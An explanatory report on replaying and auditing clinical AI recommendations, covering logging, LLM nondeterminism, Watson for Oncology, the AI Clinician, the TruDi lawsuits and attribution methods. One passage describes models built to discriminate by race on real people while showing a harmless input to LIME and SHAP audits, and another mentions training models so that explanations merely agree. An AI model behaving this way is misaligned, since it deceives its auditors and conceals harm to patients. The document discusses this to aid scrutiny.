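A patient's record keeps changing after a treatment fails. When the woman enters hospital on day five, the staff learn about her earlier antibiotic and add it to her record. If an engineer runs the software on the current record, it may recommend B, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the clinician prescribed A against the software's advice. To avoid this, the clinic needs a copy of the data exactly as the software received them on the day of the visit. The copy should include any values the software filled in. The program may convert both an empty field and the entry "no recent antibiotics" to zero, although a reader can tell them apart.

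Reconstructing a language model's recommendation takes a longer record. The clinic needs the whole prompt, which may include standing instructions from the vendor and articles the software looked up, as well as the doctor's question. It also needs the model's settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and the model's exact version. AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan trial, ran on GPT-4o, but OpenAI released several dated versions under that name.

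The record has to show the output as the clinician saw it. Suppose the screen gave 80% for A and 70% for B, and a grey line further down read "antibiotic history unavailable". An engineer who looks only at the scores would miss the warning, as would a clinician who didn't scroll down. The record should also show which alternatives the software offered, what the clinician did and when. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* (Pan, 2026) recommends logging every case in which a clinician overrides the software, along with the patient's outcome. Without those cases, a hospital would only know how patients fared when clinicians followed the advice.

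The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some of this record-keeping, although the duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (usually the developer) and the deployer (here, the clinic) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Software that recommends treatments will often count as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess.

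The Act does not require a log complete enough for a replay. It specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, so a hospital could arguably comply with a log that leaves out what the screen displayed. Six months is also short compared with how long lawsuits take. Erin Ralph, a patient in one of the lawsuits described below, was still trying to obtain documents almost two years after her operation.

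### Replaying the case

The engineer first runs the stored version on the stored inputs, unchanged, and checks that it gives 80% for A and 70% for B, as it did at the visit. If the scores differ, some part of the record is wrong or missing, and she has to find out which part before she can interpret results from altered inputs.

Suppose the scores match. She then enters the earlier antibiotic, changes nothing else and runs the model again. It now gives 50% for A and 80% for B, so the software recommends B. The model evidently has an input for recent antibiotics and treated the blank as "none".

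The corrected replay shows what the software would have recommended, but not whether B would have cured her. The earlier figures put the probability of a cure with B between 60% and 100%. The new scores could also be wrong, because any distortion in the model affects them too.

The engineer should correct only facts that somebody could have discovered on the day of the visit. Entering the laboratory's finding that the bacteria resist A might also change the recommendation to B, but nobody had that finding until the woman was in hospital. Including it in the replay would make the clinician look careless for not knowing a result that was not yet available.

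If several entries are suspect, she should try correcting them separately and in combination. For example, the kidney result may also have been out of date, and A might stay ahead when she corrects either entry alone but fall behind when she corrects both. Five suspect entries give 2⁵, or 32, combinations, which a computer can easily run.

Language models complicate this because they may give a different answer each time, so the engineer has to compare frequencies. Suppose the model recommends A in 70 of 100 runs with the antibiotic history blank, and in 10 of 100 with it filled in. The formula for the probability of necessity also applies here, with "recommends A" in place of "fails". If the model recommended A when the history was blank, the probability that it would not have done so with a complete record is at least (70 − 10) / 70, or 86%. A hundred runs give only rough frequencies (the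 70% could easily be 61% or 79%). A doctor can't create more patients like this one, but the engineer can do more runs to get better estimates.

If A never appears in 100 runs on the stored inputs, the model probably recommends it less than 3% of the time for those inputs. Either the model gave a rare answer at the woman's visit or, more likely, the stored inputs differ from what it received.

### What defeats a replay

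A language model often gives different answers to the same question even with the temperature set to zero, which should in principle remove the randomness. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab describes asking a model the same question 1,000 times at this setting and getting 80 different answers. The answers matched for the first 102 words and word fragments and then diverged. He traced the differences to the way servers process requests in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic. When he rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. A hospital that runs its own model could make the same change, which would slow the model somewhat, but one that sends its questions to a vendor has to rely on the vendor to do it.

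Vendors also change models without changing the name on the screen. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. That test has little to do with prescribing antibiotics, but a doctor using the product in both months would have had no obvious sign that anything had changed. Once a vendor withdraws a version, a hospital can't rerun the case on it unless somebody kept a copy.

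Running the case on the new version is a poor substitute for running it on the old one. If the new version switches from A to B when the engineer adds the earlier antibiotic, the old version may have done the same, or it may have had no input for recent antibiotics. Logs from the old version are better evidence. A reviewer can look for similar patients from the same weeks, some with the antibiotic field blank and some with it filled in, and compare what the software recommended for them.

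Sometimes only the vendor can investigate, and it does not share the details. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes at least 16 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the incidents to "user confusion" and some to problems with the display of data, and it declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each. Medtronic may well be right, but outsiders cannot check its conclusions.

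### Testing the possible causes

The corrected replay points to the missing prescription, but other faults may have contributed to the woman's failed treatment. Each has a test:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, under a sound recommendation | Check past forecasts of about 80% against what happened | About 80% recovered, and the other tests find nothing |
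| Wrong or missing input | Replay with the correct entry | The recommendation changes |
| A patient unlike those in the training data | Count training patients who resemble her | There are very few, or the forecasts for them were poor |
| Treatment effects distorted by doctors' choices | Compare A and B in equally sick patients, or in a randomised trial | A's advantage disappears |
| Wrong objective | Look up what the developer counted as success | It differs from what the patient needs |
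| Software fault | Calculate the scores independently from the same inputs | The results differ from the screen |
| Treatment not delivered as advised | Compare the advice with what she actually took | The drug, dose or duration differs |

None of these tests requires looking inside the model, and several don't require running it, so a hospital whose vendor refuses to cooperate can still learn a good deal from its own records.

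Chance is the most convenient explanation on the list because it means nobody was at fault. To test it, a reviewer needs records of past patients who took A after the software gave them about an 80% chance of success. If there are 1,000 of them and the forecast is sound, roughly 775 to 825 should have recovered. With only 50 patients, any recovery rate from about 69% to 91% would be consistent with the forecast, so a small clinic can't tell from its own records alone whether the forecast is sound.

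Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the woman was unlucky. Suppose 10% of the patients with a blank antibiotic field had taken a related drug, and only 50% of them recover on A, compared with 83.3% of the others. The overall rate is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 83.3%, which is 80%. The forecast is right on average but 30 percentage points too high for one patient in ten. The reviewer should therefore attribute the failure to chance only after looking for other explanations.

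Patients unlike those in the training data can be hard to recognise, because each of their characteristics may be common even when the combination is rare. Suppose that, of 10,000 training patients, 20% had poor kidney function, 2% had recently taken a related antibiotic, and the two were unrelated. Only 0.4% would have had both, leaving 40 patients from whom to learn how the two interact. Pan recommends that software display an alert when a patient falls outside the range of its training data, and that clinicians be free to override the software when important information is missing or its advice conflicts with guidelines. However, an alert that checks each measurement separately may miss a rare combination.

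### Watson for Oncology

The best-known example of dangerous advice that originated in training data is IBM's Watson for Oncology. A doctor entered a cancer patient's details, and the program sorted treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid, with links to supporting literature. In September 2017, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported in the medical news outlet *STAT* that the advice relied heavily on the preferences of doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer hospital that trained the program.

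In July 2018, the same reporters described internal IBM slides that listed "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. According to the slides, much of the trouble came from training the program on small numbers of invented patients, from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer. In one example, the program suggested a treatment that included bevacizumab, a drug that can cause serious bleeding, for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer who was already bleeding severely. Memorial Sloan Kettering told *STAT* it believed this was a test and not a real patient.

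A hospital could have caught this error without knowing how Watson worked. It could have entered the same invented man twice, once with the bleeding and once without, and compared the recommendations. If they were the same, the program either could not take in that information or gave it too little weight.

The literature links would have been less help. Hackstadt's *Beyond Explainability* describes a case in which Watson recommended a chemotherapy drug for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, although doctors use that drug only when it has. Watson cited a study showing that the drug worked. A reviewer who checked the citation would have found a real study that showed a benefit, but in patients unlike this one. And if the recommendation came from training on doctors' preferences, the study may have played no part in producing it.

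Watson for Oncology, which IBM later discontinued, also illustrates the problem of a wrong objective. In 2018, doctors at the Manipal hospitals in India reported that its advice agreed with their own cancer specialists' decisions for 93% of 638 breast cancer patients. This is fairly good evidence that the program could imitate specialists, but it doesn't show whether patients do better with the program than without it. Where the specialists are wrong, a program that imitates them perfectly is wrong too, and high agreement would conceal the problem.

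An objective can also be wrong because the program learns to predict something doctors already know. Hackstadt describes a sepsis warning model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, that relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested for this in 2024. Using predictions from the whole hospital stay, they found that the model ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not 87% of the time. This fell to 53%, hardly better than chance, when they used only predictions from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

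The reviewer would want the exact definition of "success" used in the woman's software. Perhaps the developer counted a treatment as successful if the patient didn't return to the same clinic within 14 days. Patients who became so ill that they went straight to hospital, as she did, would then count as successes. The reviewer could test this by counting those patients as failures and checking whether A still does better than B.

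### The AI Clinician

Distorted treatment effects are harder to find, because the distortion comes from doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment, which may not be in the record. The most closely examined example is probably the AI Clinician, a research system that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they have long disagreed about how much of each to use.

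The researchers trained the system on the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions. They cut each stay into four-hour steps and used 48 variables to sort the patient's condition at each step into one of 750 groups. Each treatment combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which gave 25 possible treatments. The system gained 100 points if a patient survived for 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died. It worked backwards from those results to estimate which treatment was best for each group.

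On average, the program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. The researchers then examined 79,073 admissions at other hospitals and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the program's recommendations.

That pattern could appear even if the program's advice were worthless, because of the same distortion that made antibiotic A look ten points better than B. If doctors gave unusual doses mainly to patients who were deteriorating in ways the 48 variables did not capture, those patients would die more often whatever treatment they received, and their doses would also differ most from what the program recommended.

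Omer Gottesman and colleagues raised this concern in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), along with a less obvious one about the amount of data. Past records are most informative about a new treatment plan when the doctor followed that plan throughout. Suppose a doctor's choices agree with the program's 80% of the time at each step. Over three days, or 18 steps, the chance of agreeing every time is 0.8¹⁸, or about 1.8%. That would leave about 300 of 17,083 patients. Statistical methods can make some use of the other patients' records, but even a large database may contain little evidence about the new plan.

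Later tests have given mixed results. Paul Festor, Komorowski and colleagues defined four dangerous situations in sepsis treatment and in 2022 compared the program's choices with those of doctors. The program made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors in three of the situations and did not differ significantly from them in the fourth. The researchers then changed the scoring to discourage hazardous choices and trained a safer version. This kind of test is useful because specialists can recognise a dangerous dose without knowing how the patient would have responded to a different one, but it can't show that more patients would survive.

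Zhiyao Luo and colleagues were more critical in *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination* (2024). They ran more than 17,000 evaluations of programs of this general type on a public sepsis dataset. The results depended heavily on the scoring method, and in some evaluations choosing treatments at random did better than the programs. That seems a strong reason not to accept an estimate from old records as proof that a recommendation was sound. A randomised trial remains the most reliable check. Without one, a reviewer can look for a measure of severity that the model didn't use, such as a specialist's reading of the original chest X-rays, and compare A with B among equally sick patients.

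### Faults outside the model

A sound model can still produce bad advice if the software around it has a fault. In 2016, Britain's medicines regulator warned that SystmOne, a widely used record system for general practitioners, had been miscalculating some patients' QRISK2 scores. QRISK2 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke, and doctors use it to decide whether to offer a statin. The published formula was correct, but the software did not always give it the right information. A doctor could have found the error by entering the same patient's details into a separate QRISK2 calculator and comparing the scores.

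This test is harder when the vendor keeps the formula secret. A hospital can still invent a set of patients for whom the right advice is obvious and run them through the software after every update. It can also check that one patient's results haven't ended up in another's file, and that kidney results are in the units the software expects. American laboratories usually report creatinine, a common measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre, while British ones use micromoles per litre. The same result is a number about 88 times larger in the British units.

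The final possibility is that the software gave good advice but the patient didn't receive the treatment it recommended. The woman's prescription would show whether the clinician reduced the dose, and the pharmacy's records would show whether she collected it. It is harder to establish whether she took it, but a reviewer can ask her and count the remaining tablets. The reviewer should make these checks early, because they take almost no effort and may change what needs explaining.

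### Audits and safety reports

Some faults become clear only when many cases are examined together. *The medical algorithmic audit*, which Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, describes a way to look for them. The auditors first decide what the system is for and what harm it might do. They map how it fits into patients' care, list the ways it could fail, and rank the risks. Next they collect the documents and data, including the developer's description of how it trained and tested the model. They then test the system by reading through its errors for patterns, measuring its performance in different groups of patients, and feeding it altered inputs to try to make it fail. Finally, developers and hospital staff decide what to change.

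Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used this approach on a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. Overall, the model distinguished fractured from unfractured hips better than the radiologists in the study. But the audit showed that it made more errors when the bones were already abnormal, as in Paget's disease, which distorts bone. The cut-off for reporting a fracture also performed quite differently at a second hospital. A missed fracture in a patient with Paget's disease might easily have looked like bad luck until somebody grouped the model's errors.

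National safety reports should make such patterns visible across hospitals, but they contain too little information. In 2024, Jessica Handley and colleagues judged that 108 (25%) of 429 reports to the FDA about devices that use AI were possibly related to the AI. Another 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. In a later article carried by Tuoi Tre News, Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them (about 8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest may have nothing to do with AI, or the people who filed them may have had no way of knowing whether it was involved.

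Recalls are a little more informative, because someone has decided that a product needed correcting. A research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025 linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that testing before sale misses many faults, but it doesn't show how many were in the AI.

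### The TruDi lawsuits

An injured patient who disagrees with a developer about the cause may need a court's help to get the evidence for any of these tests. Two women in Texas, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, are suing over the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. Marc Dean operated on Ralph in June 2022 and on Fernihough in May 2023. Each woman says that a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, was damaged and that she had a stroke. They allege that TruDi's AI contributed. Acclarent denies this, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that there was no credible evidence of a causal connection.

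The rise in reports to the FDA about TruDi doesn't by itself show that AI made the system less safe. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, before the AI, the FDA received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After Acclarent added the AI, the FDA received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured by November 2025. But the reports don't include the number of operations that used the system in each period. If surgeons used it ten times as often after 2021, a tenfold rise in reports would not be surprising. Publicity can also increase reporting, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

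Blaming the AI is difficult for another reason. Acclarent says the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses, but most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. The AI could have caused that, but Asharq Al-Awsat points out that the cause could also be the tracking of the instruments, or the way staff set up and used the system. A stored recording of the operation would help to separate these causes, because an engineer could replay it with the AI features switched off and see whether the displayed position of the instrument changed.

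Before she sued, Ralph tried to find out whether her injury was due to the surgeon, the specialist monitoring her nerves during the operation, or a defect in the navigation system, particularly its AI. She already had a sworn statement from Dean and testimony from the monitoring company, whose representative indicated that everything had seemed to work properly. Her lawyer told the court that Dean's records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. This would be expected if the screen had misled him, but also if he had lost track of his position for some other reason.

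A trial judge ordered Acclarent to testify and hand over documents. The appeal court in Fort Worth reversed the order on 7 June 2024, two weeks before Ralph's time to sue the company ran out. Justice Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, held that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of questioning the company before a lawsuit outweighed the burden on it. Acclarent had offered to name the supplier of the AI component and to say whether the FDA had approved it. Ralph's lawyer wanted to know more, including who had checked that the software wasn't making "predictive guesses" about sinus anatomy. After the ruling, Ralph had to file a lawsuit to get documents that might have helped her decide whether she had a case.

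Courts are more willing to order disclosure once a lawsuit is under way. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that on 21 September 2026 the Fifth Court of Appeals in Texas rejected a petition from Acclarent over the release of blacked-out parts of documents in a TruDi case. The court did not decide whether the system had injured anyone.

Fernihough's allegations give an idea of what such papers might contain. She claims that Dean warned Acclarent about unresolved problems before it added the AI, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning, and a protective order kept reporters from seeing the material behind her claims. Dean was a consultant to Acclarent and received more than $550,000 between 2014 and 2024, so both sides would have reason to examine his account closely.

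If the 80% target exists, it might help show that Acclarent accepted a known risk, but it would not show that the software was wrong during Fernihough's operation. To show that, her lawyers would need evidence from the operation itself, such as the scan, the recorded positions of the instruments and the image on the screen.

Courts have ordered similar disclosure in disputes over insurance. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota granted part of a request for UnitedHealth Group's documents about an algorithm called nH Predict. Patients' families say the company used it to stop paying for care that patients still needed. The request covered how staff used the algorithm, what training they had and who supervised it. Such documents could show whether staff treated the algorithm's output almost as an order, even if it was officially only a suggestion.

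Unlike Ralph, a hospital can negotiate with the vendor before anything goes wrong. Asharq Al-Awsat advises hospitals to record the software version, the information it displayed and how the medical team responded, and to use the purchase contract to require the vendor to cooperate with investigations. If the software changes often, the contract should probably also require the vendor to keep a working copy of every version used in treating patients, for as long as a patient can still sue.

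## Getting reasons from a prediction model

The corrected replay showed that the software would have recommended B if its input had included the woman's earlier antibiotic. Her family may still ask why it recommended A from the record it was given. A vendor will often answer with a feature attribution. The best-known kind is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

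### Shapley values

SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide among the model's inputs the gap between this patient's score and the average score. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to split a team's winnings when each player's contribution depends on who has already joined.

The score to explain here is A's predicted advantage over B, which for the woman is 80% minus 70%, or 0.10. (Explaining the 80% alone would bring in everything that helps patients recover on either drug.) Take a cut-down version of her software with only two inputs, age and kidney function, and suppose that a quarter of all patients fall into each box:

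| A's predicted advantage over B | Reduced kidney function | Normal kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| **65 or older** | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| **Under 65** | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The average over all patients is 0.02. It is 0.06 when only her kidney function is known, 0.02 when only her age is known, and 0.10 when both are known.

SHAP then reveals the inputs one at a time. If kidney function comes first, it raises the score by 0.04, from 0.02 to 0.06, and age then adds another 0.04. If age comes first, it adds nothing, and kidney function then adds 0.08. There is no reason to prefer either order, so SHAP averages each input's contribution across the two. Kidney function gets 0.06 and age gets 0.02, which add up to the 0.08 by which her score exceeds the average.

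For any number of inputs *n*, the amount for input *i* is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the average score when only those inputs are known. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction is the share of possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. With two inputs, each fraction is one half.

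The number of sets doubles with each added input. A model with 48 variables, like the AI Clinician, would have about 281 trillion sets. The software therefore usually estimates the amounts from a sample or uses a shortcut that works for one type of model.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the score among the inputs has three attractive properties. The amounts add up to the score, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's amount never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof applies only after somebody has chosen which patients to average over and decided what it means for an input to be unknown, though a vendor could easily present it as proof that SHAP finds *the* reasons.

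### The comparison group

Suppose a kidney specialist repeats the analysis, comparing the woman only with patients who share her reduced kidney function. Their average is 0.06. Reduced kidney function now gets 0, because everyone in the group has it, and age gets 0.04. Both calculations are correct, but kidney function would be the main reason for recommending A in a report based on all patients, while age would be the only reason in the specialist's report.

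The specialist's report could badly mislead a reviewer because it gives all the credit to the woman's age and 0 to her kidney function. According to the table, normal kidney function would have changed her score to −0.06, and the software would have recommended B. If she had instead been under 65, her score would have been 0.02, and the software would still have recommended A.

Neither report explains why the drug failed, since both divide up a forecast that the model made before she took the first tablet. The unrecorded antibiotic cannot appear in either. A model with an input for recent antibiotics might add a line such as "recent antibiotics: none, +0.01". That line would describe the calculation accurately but be wrong about the woman, because her antibiotic was never recorded. A clinician who knew about the other prescription could spot the mistake there, or just as easily in a plain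 list of the inputs.

There are also two ways to calculate the average score when only her age is known. The conditional method averages the scores of real patients her age. The interventional method replaces the age in every patient's record with hers, leaves the rest unchanged, and averages the new scores. The two methods agree in the table above because age and kidney function are unrelated in it. In real patients, kidney function tends to decline with age, so the methods can give different averages.

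A different model might not use age at all, and score A's advantage as 0.10 for anyone with reduced kidney function and 0 for everyone else. If 20% of all patients and 60% of older patients have reduced kidney function, the conditional method gives 0.06 to kidney function and 0.02 to age, as before. It credits age, which the model doesn't use, because older patients are more likely to have reduced kidney function. The interventional method gives 0.08 to kidney function and nothing to age.

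Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages, then simplify the calculation by assuming the inputs are unrelated. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) notes that conditional averages are hard to estimate and that SHAP software uses the interventional version by default. It is probably better for investigating a recommendation, because conditional averages can credit an input the model ignores, which makes the explanation unfaithful. But the interventional version creates impossible patients, such as a 30-year-old with the medical history of a 90-year-old, and the model's scores for them may be erratic. Anyone who reports an attribution should state the method and the comparison group.

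### Local surrogate models

LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, replaces the model with a simpler one that imitates it near a single patient. The program makes many copies of the woman's record with random alterations and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In Lundberg and Lee's notation, LIME looks for the simple formula *g* that minimises

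L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where *f* is the real model, π measures how close each copy is to the patient, L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* on those copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

LIME's answer depends on what counts as close. Suppose A's advantage falls sharply when kidney filtration rises above 60, and the woman's is 45. If the altered copies range from 40 to 50, LIME will give kidney function no weight. If they range from 20 to 80, it may give kidney function the largest weight. Because the alterations are random, two runs can also give different weights. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb, and that with one particular weighting of the copies, the same procedure produces Shapley values.

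LIME and SHAP both query the model on altered copies of real records, which a dishonest developer can exploit. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race when they scored real people but used a harmless input when they scored altered copies. The two methods then often reported the harmless input as the main reason for the score. A medical vendor is unlikely to go this far, but the possibility is a good reason for a court to let the patient's expert run the model instead of relying on the vendor's printout.

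### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "had her kidney function been normal, the system would have recommended treatment B." Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation in 2017. To find one, a program searches for the smallest change to the patient's record that produces a different output.

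The statement covers only the software's advice, not how the woman would have done on B. A big advantage is that anyone with access to the model can check the statement by rerunning the model once.

Several such statements are usually true of the same recommendation. In the full model, "had her kidney function been normal" and "had the earlier antibiotic been on her record" might both lead to B. The vendor would presumably prefer to cite her kidneys, and the family's lawyer the missing prescription. The search may also miss the antibiotic if the program can't alter blank fields. Which change counts as "smallest" depends on how somebody decided to compare ten years of age with ten units of kidney filtration. Some changes also make no medical sense, such as normal kidney function in a patient whose other blood results still show kidney failure. An investigator can avoid much of this by listing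 each single change that reverses the advice and marking which ones correspond to real errors in the record.

### When attributions disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods give different reasons for the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into such disagreements. They then applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to models trained on four datasets, which covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

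For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods sometimes ranked the inputs in orders that were closer to opposite than to identical. Agreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, when the researchers treated patches of each image as the inputs. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

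None of these datasets is medical, and disagreement doesn't prove that any particular method is wrong. Some methods measure how the score would respond to a tiny change in an input, while SHAP compares the patient with an average. These calculations answer different questions, as did the comparisons with two different groups in the woman's case. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the explanations are right either, because developers can produce it deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training a model so that the methods agree about it more often. A hospital that saw two matching explanations of such a model could reasonably mistake them for independent confirmation.

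Retraining a model can also change how its inputs are ranked. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report in *The Attribution Impossibility* that the ranking was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets when they retrained the same kind of model from a different random starting point. Their core argument applies to inputs such as creatinine and urea, which both rise when the kidneys fail. A model can rely mainly on either one and predict about equally well. A faithful ranking puts first whichever of the two the model relies on more. If two models rely on different inputs, a ranking that stays the same must therefore be unfaithful to one of them, unless it ranks the inputs as tied.

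This is a preprint by three independent researchers. It mostly concerns rankings across all patients, so the 68% doesn't measure how often the explanation of one patient's score would change. The argument seems sound, and it gives another reason to keep the version of the model used in the patient's treatment. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models. That makes sense for learning which inputs matter in general, but it would be a mistake in the woman's case because at least 24 of those models had no part in her treatment.

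### What an attribution can't establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more basic limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider attribution methods that are "complete" and "linear". In a complete method, the amounts assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average. In a linear method, if a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input's amount depends only on its own contribution. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.

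Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether A's advantage would rise or fall if the woman's kidney function were slightly better. She looks at the attribution and applies some rule to decide. Her rule has a sensitivity (how reliably it detects a rise) and a specificity (how reliably it recognises a fall). The theorem states that for flexible models such as neural networks,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

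whatever rule she uses. Tossing a coin achieves 50% on both, so no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The proof works because the amounts depend on the comparison patients as well as on the woman. In any model, the amount for kidney function can be set to any value by changing the scores for patients very different from her, while the scores for her and patients like her stay the same. Two models can therefore produce the same attribution for her and respond in opposite ways to a better kidney result.

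So a positive amount doesn't mean that increasing the input would increase the score. If A's predicted advantage is greatest at a temperature of 38.5°C and falls on either side, a patient at 39°C may get a positive amount for temperature because most other patients are further from the peak, but a higher fever would lower her score. An amount of zero doesn't mean that the input is irrelevant, either. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials for treating Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

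The theorem shows that any rule will fail on some models, but a particular hospital's model may not be one of them. It also doesn't cover simple yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a patient recently took an antibiotic. So the researchers also tested ordinary neural networks, training ten on each of several standard datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved one input at a time up and down by 10% of its range, recorded how the model's output changed, and checked whether the attribution would have predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method performed close to chance.

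They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. To see how the woman's kidney function affected her score, this means rerunning her case with about 20 different kidney values and comparing the scores, which takes a computer almost no time.

### Heat maps

For images, the attribution is a heat map. The simplest method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, makes a similar calculation for the coarser patterns that a neural network detects in its last layers. Another approach covers one part of the image at a time and measures how much the output changes.

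In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied the scrambling test described earlier to heat maps. They randomised a trained network layer by layer and redrew the maps. The maps from the simple pixel method and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps even after the network had lost everything it had learned. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

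In a separate test, the researchers trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Some of the first network's maps still looked convincing, although it had learned nothing useful. The medical equivalent would be to train a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and get heat maps that a radiologist would approve.

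Later researchers have qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. If an image shows one object on an empty background, almost any map will highlight the object. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the network's gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, respond to scrambling. So failing the test on one task doesn't rule out a method. Even when a method passes, the result shows only that its map depends in some way on the model.

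*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven kinds of heat map with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of chest X-rays, and a separate group did the same to provide a human benchmark. The researchers checked whether the brightest point of each heat map fell inside the outline. According to the July 2022 version of their preprint, the best method, Grad-CAM, did so on average 29.4% less often than the benchmark group. The gap was 65.9% for lung lesions. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the model ranked X-rays that contained one above those that didn't about 97% of the time, but the brightest point was on the device in only 36% of cases. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* quotes the team's conclusion that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

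When a map misses the finding, the model may have been using some other part of the image. A newer experiment suggests that this explains some of the gap between the maps and radiologists. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each square separately and averages the scores, so a map of the scores shows exactly how much each square contributed. On the same collection of X-rays, the brightest point of this map fell inside the radiologists' outline 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on a conventional network and 81.4% for a radiologist. A map can therefore be faithful and still miss the finding about half the time. For an enlarged heart, a radiologist outlines the whole organ, but a model may be able to detect the enlargement from the edges alone.

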